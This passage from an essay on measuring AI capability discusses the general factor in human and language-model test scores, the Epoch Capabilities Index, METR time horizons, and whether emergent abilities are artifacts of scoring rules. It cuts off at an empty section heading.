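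Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that AGI is mathematically impossible because a computer can only run mathematical models, and nobody can obtain an adequate model of a system as complex as a human being in a changing environment. Such systems are non-ergodic, meaning roughly that an average over many cases can be a poor guide to how one case develops over time.

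One of their examples is a bet that multiplies a person's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average gain is 5% a round, but someone who starts with $100, wins once and loses once is left with $90. Almost everyone who keeps playing loses nearly everything. Similarly, a model that does well on past data may fail when conditions change.

This is a good reason not to treat past performance as a guarantee, but it doesn't show that a machine must fail. Landgrebe and Smith also say that human brains respond well to non-ergodic situations without preparation. Brains evidently do this without a complete mathematical model of the world, so it is unclear why a machine would need one. A machine also doesn't have to copy a brain to match its performance, as chess programs show.

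Landgrebe and Smith cite OpenAI's audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that a strong model often failed. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that several companies' models could reproduce some of the stored solutions, probably because the models had seen them in training. Landgrebe and Smith say that such defects in a benchmark weaken the evidence for general intelligence but are not evidence that it is impossible. Their thesis covers every machine that anyone could ever build, while a flawed benchmark concerns only particular tests.

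But they also predict that well-protected, constantly renewed tests will show that machines can't cope with material absent from their training data. This broad prediction already looks wrong, since an OpenAI model has produced a new proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. They could reply that mathematics is much tidier than the open-ended situations they have in mind. Even if machines did fail the new tests, this would be evidence only about those machines, not all possible ones.

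If an AI test turns out to be faulty, that alone shows only that its scores can't settle the question, just as a reading of 70 kilograms on a broken bathroom scale is no evidence for or against the person weighing 70 kilograms. Knowing how the test is faulty can tell us more. Leaked answers tend to make scores too high, and marking that rejects correct answers makes them too low.

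## Whether test scores reveal one general ability

One way to look for a general ability is to check whether AI systems that do well on one test also tend to do well on unrelated ones.

### The general factor in people

Psychologists have studied this question in people for more than a century. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that one doesn't help predict the other. Spearman reported a correlation of 0.83 between classics and French and 0.51 even between mathematics and music, and none of the correlations was negative. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold and have since found it in many sets of mental tests. To explain it, Spearman proposed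 that every test draws on a single general ability, g, as well as on a skill specific to that test.

Principal component analysis is a common way to measure how much of the variation in test scores a single dimension can cover. Researchers first rescale the tests so that each has the same average and spread. They then find the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from person to person, which is called the first principal component. Suppose French and mathematics scores have a correlation of 0.6. The best weights are equal, so the component is in effect each person's average, and it accounts for 80% of the variance (the usual measure of spread). The remaining 20% lies in the difference between the two scores, which shows whether a person does relatively better in French or mathematics.

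If k tests all have the same positive correlation r with one another, the first component's share is:

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

A single factor would still account for 50% of the variance in two completely unrelated tests, and 25% in four, so the percentage means little without the number of tests. In people, a general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in large sets of tests.

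### A cause or a summary

*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two interpretations of g, the general factor in test scores, as a common cause of the scores or as a summary of them. It illustrates the first with a box of cheap thermometers carried from place to place. Their readings would have a strong general factor, temperature, which causes them all. It illustrates the second with an economic index, a single number that only summarises many others.

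Spearman took g to be a cause, like temperature. In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson replied that test scores could correlate without any general ability. He proposed that the mind has a huge number of small, independent parts, and that each test uses some of them. Suppose there are 100 parts and each test uses a random 50. Any two tests will share about 25, which gives a correlation of about 0.5. This is close to the usual correlation between people's scores on different tests, even though none of the parts is a general ability.

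A third possibility is that abilities help one another grow, as when a larger vocabulary makes it easier to reason and better reasoning makes it easier to learn words. Van der Maas and colleagues note that a simple version of this model predicts exactly the same correlations as a single common cause. Correlations alone therefore can't settle the dispute, and other evidence hasn't either. Critics of Thomson point out that brain damage sometimes harms one very specific ability, and critics of g object that researchers still don't agree on what g is after a century.

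Whether g is a cause of test performance or a summary of test scores matters for both the threshold view and the profile view. If g is a cause, there could be a fact about how much of it a mind has, and perhaps about where an important threshold falls, whereas any threshold on a summary is a convention. The profile view denies that there is a single true total, so it is compatible with g as a summary but hard to reconcile with g as a cause.

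### A stronger general factor in language models

Language models are convenient subjects because thousands of them have taken the same tests. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) compares 591 models on 12 tests of common sense, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. These were the models left from 3,862 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them, after near-copies were removed. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance in scores.

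Part of the reason may be that models can take longer tests than people and don't get tired, so chance affects their scores less. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was lower, at 0.63, but still above the human figure. The tests were also more alike than those in a good set of tests for people. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and none tested spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. The three tests of specialist knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or more, so they were almost the same test.

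Ilić and Gignac expected to find four narrower abilities beneath the general one, taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence. That model gave impossible results, including negative variances, so they settled on a general factor plus one smaller factor for knowledge and reading. This slightly weakens the case for AI profiles that borrow their list of abilities from people, but the test battery was too narrow to be well suited to detecting separate abilities.

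Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" and avoided the word "intelligence", partly because they had no spatial tests and partly because a test of intelligence needs problems that are new to the person taking it. A model that has read much of the internet may be showing what it has learned, which psychologists call achievement. They cite IBM's Watson, which was built to play the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and beat two of its champions in 2011. Gignac argued in an earlier paper with Eva Szodorai that the evidence may fit achievement better than intelligence, but he and Ilić leave the question open.

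Even a very strong general factor is not evidence that a model has reached human level, because it describes how scores vary between models, and a group of very weak models could have one too. It also can't reveal an ability that every model lacks. If every model scored zero for long-term memory storage, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, the scores on that test would not vary, so they could not correlate with other scores, and the missing ability would not make the general factor look weaker.

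Studies differ on how many factors explain models' test scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that a single factor explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks, and interprets this partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Ilić's single factor with the three that Burnell found in 2023, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. It attributes the conflict to studies that don't meet the method's preconditions, such as a sufficiently diverse set of tests.

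### Why scores could rise together without a common ability

Suppose children aged 5 to 15 take a spelling test and do a long jump. The older ones do better at both, so the results correlate strongly. Among the ten-year-olds alone, good spellers may jump no further than poor ones.

Language models have the same problem, because later models tend to be better at everything. Krakauer (2026) tries to measure this effect in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, using data on 14 benchmarks and 39 models released from 2019 to 2025. Krakauer reports that only 42% of the model-benchmark pairs have a score, although the stated count of 246 out of 546 is 45%. Only 19 models had scores on all five of the main benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K and the harder MATH (both mathematics), HumanEval (programming), and GPQA Diamond (advanced science). For those 19, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance.

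Release date alone explained 47% to 72% of the variance in scores on each benchmark. When Krakauer subtracted a linear trend over time, the first component's share of the variance fell to 77%, and all ten correlations stayed positive. The general factor therefore reflects more than newer models outscoring older ones.

The general factor could still largely reflect model size, since companies often release large and small models at about the same time. In Ilić and Gignac's data, it correlated at 0.54 with a model's number of parameters, the values the model learns in training. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* fits a statistical model that separates size from ability. The dominant factor then disappears, and the remaining abilities predict results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than earlier methods based on size do. A larger model might be better at many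 separate skills without having one general skill, just as a bigger school can have both a better orchestra and a better football team.

Krakauer names two further problems. Most of the models learned from overlapping collections of internet text, which may be why they share strengths. Developers also know which benchmarks people watch and work to raise their scores on them.

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, performance on seemingly unrelated tasks depends on one underlying ability, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things. This resembles the dispute between Spearman and Thomson,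 and Epoch AI accepts that benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

In the deep world, a high score would be a reason to expect good results even on untested work that no developer had prepared for, while in the contingent world it would mostly be a reason to expect them on work that somebody had paid to include in training. Epoch AI proposes distinguishing the two by checking whether an unusual new benchmark correlates with the rest. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't tell what is unusual for it.

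### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer also divides the models into four periods and repeats the analysis in each, using four of the main benchmarks (all but GPQA Diamond).

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
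| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that developers in 2023 were all building larger models and training them on more data, so their models improved at everything together. They then began to specialise. The last period starts with OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A second component seems to appear then, separating models that search deeply from models that recall broadly.

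The last row contains only four models. Krakauer calls its two-factor pattern a descriptive observation and says that any rigorous conclusions are provisional because there is little data. The usual check is to shuffle each benchmark's scores among the models thousands of times and see whether the real data have a larger component than the shuffled data. Krakauer could not apply this check to four models and four tests. In the seven analyses where it was possible, it confirmed only the first component each time.

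The 64% figure is even weaker evidence than this caution implies. If four models had completely random scores on four tests, the first component would still explain a little over 60% of the variance on average, because so few points nearly always fall roughly along some line. A figure near 64% would therefore be unsurprising even if there were no general factor, so it can't show that the general factor has weakened.

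The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, is better evidence but has other possible explanations. The 92% period lasted about a year, during which the typical MATH score rose by about 34 percentage points, while the next period lasted about six months. Some of the extra agreement in the longer period could therefore come from later models being better at everything, although Krakauer argues that each period is too short for time trends to be responsible.

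Saturation could also weaken the correlations, because much of the order among the top models is then due to chance. Krakauer fitted curves to the best score achieved so far on each benchmark and estimated that MMLU would level off at 94% and GPQA Diamond at 92%. These estimates are rough. The MMLU curve has four adjustable parameters and only seven data points, and it fits barely better than a straight line. The same method gives HumanEval a ceiling of 104%, an impossible score.

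Krakauer then subtracts the general factor from the scores. In what remains, MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlate, as do GSM8K and HumanEval, but each pair correlates negatively with the other. Krakauer takes this to mean that models gain in one area at the expense of another.

Some of this opposition comes from the arithmetic. The five benchmarks count almost equally in the general factor, so subtracting it is much like subtracting each model's average. The five leftovers must then add up to about zero, so a model that is above its average on one benchmark must be below it on another. If the leftovers all varied by the same amount across models, their average correlation would be −0.25 for any group of models, and Krakauer's figure is −0.24. The grouping into pairs is more informative, although the link between MATH and GPQA Diamond was much weaker in mid-2024 than in the year before.

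Krakauer concludes that AI is developing along more dimensions instead of moving towards a single general intelligence. This would support the profile view, but the data so far show one strong factor and only hints of a second. The data don't provide a cutoff for the threshold view either. Krakauer's scale for the general factor runs from 0 for Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of the 19 models, to 100 for o1-preview, with GPT-4 at 58. A score of 100 means only that no model in the sample did better.

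### Where leading models diverge

Comparing models of a similar age avoids much of the problem with time. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same subject, such as mathematics, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different subjects. It warns that benchmarks covering many years of models tend to agree more, while those covering only recent models might rank some of them differently.

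In Epoch AI's own component analysis, the first component explains about half the variance, and a second is borderline significant. Models that score high on the second component are good at agentic tasks (those that require a series of actions) and weaker at vision and mathematics. Epoch AI named this component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI counts this as a little evidence for the contingent world.

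Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that the pattern has lasted, with the strength in software engineering appearing across most generations of Claude, although the gap in mathematics may be narrowing. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and this finding relies on versions of the index that use only the benchmarks from one subject. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a mathematics score of 160 means that a model did as well on the mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general score of 160. Because the comparison is with other models, these scores can't show whether AI in general is better at mathematics than at software engineering. They can also be noisy, since a model needs results on only two benchmarks in a subject to get a score.

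In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* gave these scores for two leading models:

| Model | General | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | not given | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 scored higher in software engineering. The differences are small on a scale where GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they are compatible with a strong general factor. They still matter to anyone choosing a model or setting a pass mark. With a pass mark of 165, Astra would pass on the general index and fail on software engineering, while Fable 5.1 would do the reverse.

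## Whether capability can be measured in real units

GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 2 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but this lead is hard to interpret without knowing how much capability a point represents. In *General capability*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lewis (2026) argues that a point doesn't represent a fixed amount of capability on this index or any other measure of AI capability.

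### The missing y-axis

Graphs of AI progress usually plot some measure of capability on the y-axis against time. Lewis argues that AI capability has "no good y-axis" because existing measures can rank models but don't reliably provide an interval scale, which is needed to show that progress is accelerating, or a ratio scale, which is needed to call one model "twice as capable" as another.

Suppose models from three successive years score 1, 4 and 9 on a measure of capability. The gains are 3 and then 5, so progress seems to be speeding up. The square roots of the scores are 1, 2 and 3, which looks like steady progress, and their logarithms are 0, 0.60 and 0.95, which looks like a slowdown. All three versions put the models in the same order, so we can't use evidence about the order to choose between them.

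Lewis's explanation is that a test result has to be closely tied to the thing it measures, and that thing has to be closely tied to what people care about. A stopwatch measures a sprinter's speed accurately, and being good at sprinting is almost entirely a matter of speed. It measures a footballer's speed just as accurately, but running twice as fast doesn't make someone twice as good at football. When either connection is loose, the results can still give the right ranking without showing how large the gaps are, as with exam marks.

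Some claims about the speed of AI progress require only a ranking of models by capability. If the leading AI companies took two years to get from one model's level to another's, and a rival later made the same advance in one year, the rival was faster on any scale that keeps the models in order. Comparing this year's progress at the frontier with last year's is harder because the two years start and end at different levels.

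### Elo ratings

Chess players do have a scale with equal steps, at least for winning. Under the Elo system, player A's expected score against player B is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

A and B are the players' ratings, and a draw counts as half a win. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, a lead of 200 gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%, or odds of 10 to 1. These figures are the same for beginners and masters. The same method can rank language models if people vote for the better of two answers.

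A model that wins ten votes for every one it loses needn't be ten times as capable, because voters might nearly always prefer an answer that is only slightly better. Lewis points out that the best chess programs now never lose to people, but we might hesitate to call them infinitely better at chess.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index treats benchmarks rather like opponents of different strengths. Epoch AI uses this formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

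score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

The slope controls how quickly scores rise. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example, have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model would need to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

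Nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or slopes beforehand, so Epoch AI estimates them together by finding the values that best fit all the scores. Similarly, a teacher could compare students who sat different exams if other students had sat both, by using those students' marks to work out which exam was harder and adjust for it. Models tested on several benchmarks make the same adjustment possible in the index, which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's overview.

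The size of the capability gap between two scores depends on the chosen curve. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, a model that scores 27% is about 1 unit below the benchmark's difficulty, a model that scores 50% is level with it, and a model that scores 88% is about 2 units above it. The step from 50% to 88% is therefore about twice as big as the step from 27% to 50%. Statisticians also use a lopsided S-curve called the complementary log-log, on which the step from 50% to 88% is only about 1.4 times as big as the step from 27% to 50%.

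Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Lewis objects that the steps are equal only because the formula makes them so. IQ has the same problem, since the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only by convention.

Lewis doesn't think the choice of curve matters much for the overall picture. Scores on the index correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so most reasonable curves would give similar graphs. A more worrying assumption is that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. If the shapes can differ, the data determine only the order of the models.

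The index's zero and its unit are also conventions. Adding 50 to every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, so benchmark results can't determine where zero is. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, gave GPT-5 2.65 and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81. GPT-5's score is 46% higher than Claude's on the paper's scale and 15% higher on Epoch AI's, and neither percentage measures how much more capable it is.

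### What the index is good for

Single benchmarks saturate too quickly to show long trends, and many pairs of models have never taken the same test. Epoch AI built the index mainly to get around these problems, and it does this fairly well. Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and the resulting ranking broadly matched people's experience of using the models. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, a model's single capability number accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores.

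Ho and colleagues also used the index for forecasting. The best models had been improving on it by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending that trend gave a score of around 4.4 by October 2028. They call this a naive forecast, since a shortage of computing power could slow the trend and AI's own contributions to research could speed it up. They found that the same method, used in September 2024, would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because reasoning models arrived.

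Detecting an acceleration is harder. In simulations, their method usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations where nothing had changed. In the real data, the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year at a breakpoint in April 2024, a factor of 1.95, just short of their threshold of 2.

Lewis offers another explanation for that change. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. These benchmarks also separate models more sharply than the older ones. The index may therefore have started measuring something slightly different just as the models changed. A possible objection is that Epoch AI found the same acceleration using only mathematics benchmarks and in a version of METR's time horizon, which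 measures AI by the length of tasks it can do. It didn't find one on WeirdML. Lewis thinks his explanation fits these results too, but calls the evidence far from conclusive.

### The current leaders and their shifting scores

Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it soon afterwards. If index points are equal in size, the leaders are now further ahead of GPT-5 than GPT-5 was ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But no score marks human level, so the record doesn't show how close these models are to it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its own employees.

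A model's published score can change. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra 166 in September and 169 in November. Epoch AI says it fits all the data jointly, so new results can slightly shift the scores of models that nobody has retested. For example, if several strong new models do badly on a benchmark, its estimated difficulty will rise, and so will the estimated capability of an older model that did well on it.

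The index's methods have also changed. Ho and colleagues found the best-fitting values by least squares, while the current version uses Bayesian statistics, which give each model a range of plausible scores. Aigazine reports that an earlier update began using a model's best result across all its settings instead of scoring each setting separately. It is unclear which change, if any, explains Astra's extra 3 points. That shift is bigger than Astra's 2-point lead over Fable 5.1 in September, so it makes sense to compare only scores from the same edition of the index.

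### Why scores near a ceiling are less precise

A benchmark can measure capability only within a limited range, and it loses precision near the top of that range. In a simple model built with Epoch AI's public code, a score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 implies an index score of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4.

Because the curve is S-shaped, each extra index point raises the expected score by about 5 percentage points around 50% but by only about 1 around 95%. If chance moves a result by 4 percentage points, the capability estimate therefore moves by less than one index point in the middle of the range and by about four near the top.

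This calculation probably exaggerates the problem because it assumes that chance moves scores by the same amount at every score level. In Epoch AI's own formula, the noise shrinks as scores approach 0 or 100%. This would make the margin at 95% about 1.7 points instead of 4, which is still more than twice the margin at 50%.

A test designer can widen the range of ability a test measures well by mixing easy and hard questions, but if the test's length is fixed, each level gets fewer questions and is measured less precisely. A test with 1,000 questions at one level of difficulty measures models near that level very precisely but gives little information about others.

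### Measuring AI in human time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to understand. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that an AI completes half the time. OpenAI's o3, for example, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed, using a geometric mean. The AI then makes six attempts at each task. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can mark them automatically. METR fits a curve to the results:

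log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the AI's chance of success on a task, t is the time people take to complete it, and a and b are constants chosen to fit the curve. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. It measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

A model with a 50% success rate may still succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

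The horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. In February 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes for 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes for 80%. These figures imply that each doubling of task length cuts the model's odds of success by about 31%. Extending this trend to 99% success would give a horizon of about nine seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

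METR updated its measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizons of frontier models are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. 虎嗅网's figure of about 12 hours for Astra predates this update.

### Running short of long tasks

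Measuring a long horizon requires tasks too long for the AI to complete, and METR has struggled to keep enough of them. *How to game the METR plot* points out that frontier progress in 2025 took place between horizons of one and four hours, where METR had only 14 tasks. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do.

Small decisions in the analysis then started to matter more. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier models. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell to about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), writing after joining METR, gave that figure a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it because, when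 a model succeeds at nearly all the available tasks, there is little evidence about where it would start to fail.

In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that the November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. These should help, but METR had to estimate how long people would take on them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

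### A straight line on one scale is an exponential on the other

The index and the time horizon seem to give very different pictures of progress. The index has risen in a fairly straight line, while the time horizon has shot upwards. But Epoch AI noted when it launched the index that a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. Suppose a model with an index score of 130 has a horizon of 10 minutes:

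| Index score | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 130 | 10 minutes |
| 135 | 20 minutes |
| 140 | 40 minutes |
| 145 | 80 minutes |
| 150 | 160 minutes |

If the index rises by 5 points every four months, its graph is a straight line, but a graph of the horizon for the same models curves upwards exponentially. A logarithmic axis, which gives every doubling the same amount of space, turns that curve into a straight line. The two graphs are therefore consistent with the same rate of improvement in AI.

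Ho and colleagues fitted a version of this relationship, which accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

They used it to translate their forecast for October 2028 into a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The result is very sensitive to the score. With a week counted as 168 hours, raising the score from 4.4 to 4.5 lengthens the horizon from about 11 weeks to about 17.

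Lewis thinks it is a mistake to treat the horizon as proportional to capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to these figures, that one upgrade would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

The horizon's exponential growth may come from the human task times used to measure it. Lewis suggests that the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. Someone who knows basic arithmetic can answer a times-table question in a second but might need weeks with textbooks to answer one from a mathematics PhD exam. If so, an AI whose ability improves steadily will have a horizon that grows exponentially. METR's raw results fit this idea, since each extra 6% of tasks solved corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon.

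Whether the exponential matters depends on the question. A manager deciding which projects to give to an AI might care about hours, and for that purpose an increase from four hours to eight is a real doubling, though it isn't evidence that the AI has become twice as intelligent.

### Whether an hour is always the same amount of difficulty

An hour is a real unit of time, but equal changes in task length may not be equal changes in difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this using METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. They replaced this straight-line assumption with a flexible curve. By all 12 of their measures, the curve better predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting.

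The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range were about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising evenly with human time on longer tasks, and the newest models have horizons in this longer range.

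They also estimated each system's underlying ability at the tasks without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched the horizons from the straight-line method more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's graph may therefore be a good guide to ability at this set of software tasks even where its times in minutes and hours are inaccurate.

Errors in the human times affect the horizon more than its rate of growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible systematic errors could move horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3, while doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time were twice as long as METR thought, for example, every horizon would double but the time between doublings would stay the same. The analysis couldn't rule out that METR gave its harder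 tasks to stronger professionals, in which case the error would grow with task length and could change the trend as well.

The type of work matters even more. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for its usual tasks, partly because of the models' poor visual perception. It estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

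Converting the index into hours carries the same risk. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons estimated from index scores with figures from work inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The conversion relies on tidy tasks with automatic marking, so it is unlikely to hold for messier work.

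### Replies to the y-axis argument

Some readers of Lewis's post replied that imperfect measures can still be useful, and that the correlations between tests give "more capable" some meaning. Lewis agrees, but this supports only a ranking of systems. Another reply was that people have measured and predicted complicated things before. Temperature is an encouraging example, because early mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed about the size of a degree until physicists had a theory to settle it. But physicists could check their instruments against freezing and boiling water, and Lewis sees very few such fixed points for AI.

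Lewis accepts that, even without a unit, people can roughly compare the gaps between models as well as rank them. Most people would agree, for instance, that the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-5 is bigger than the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Claims about very large differences can therefore be reasonable, but a claim that progress sped up by 20% last year depends too much on the choice of scale.

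For finer comparisons, Lewis recommends asking narrower questions that have their own units. The price customers will pay for an upgrade is in money, which has a true zero, but it measures the upgrade's value to them rather than the model's gain in capability. Someone worried about AI and cybersecurity could look at the number of attacks or the price of insurance.

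## Whether sudden jumps belong to the ability or to the scoring

The choice of scoring rule can make steady progress look like a sudden jump, just as the choice of scale can make it look like a speed-up. This matters most for the threshold view, because a jump in scores looks like evidence that a system has crossed the threshold.

### The claim that abilities emerge

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They showed eight tasks on which models scored near chance up to a certain size and much better beyond it. In one task, arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, small versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, got almost no problems right, but the score jumped at 13 billion parameters. The score for Google's LaMDA jumped at 68 billion.

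Today's models do such sums easily, but the claim still matters because it implies that tests of small models can't show what larger ones will do. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was the cause, but Google later beat chance with PaLM, a model about three times as large, without the design changes they had suggested.

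### How scoring can create a jump

Suppose a task has ten steps and a model succeeds only if it gets every step right. If it has probability p of getting each step right, independently of the others, its chance of completing the task is p¹⁰.

| Accuracy on each step | Average number of steps right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
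| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

The number of correct steps creeps towards its maximum, while the completion rate rises more than eightfold. Both columns describe the same models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that all-or-nothing scoring explains most reported jumps. Small tests make the effect stronger. A model with 50% accuracy on each step of a ten-step task would complete the task about once in 1,000 attempts, so on a test of 100 such tasks it would probably score zero, the same as a model with no ability.

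"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (Schaeffer et al., 2023) tested whether sudden jumps come from the scoring by having GPT-3 models of four sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When only a perfect answer earned credit, scores on the longer answers jumped at the largest sizes. When the answers were scored by how many changes it would take to correct them, the same answers improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest model was right more often than chance.

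*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* also examines BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and finds that two of its 39 scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the reported jumps. One rule gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model's top choice is correct. The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tests used those two rules. The LaMDA results are better evidence, because the model's jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared under a graded score.

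Researchers also created sudden jumps on purpose by changing the scoring. As image networks grew larger, they reproduced pictures with steadily smaller errors. But when the researchers counted only the pictures whose error fell below a cut-off, the networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly.

These experiments show that a jump in scores is weak evidence of a jump in ability, but the paper states explicitly that they don't rule out real jumps in ability. Schaeffer was less cautious when speaking to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, saying that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric.

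### Jumps that survive a smoother measure

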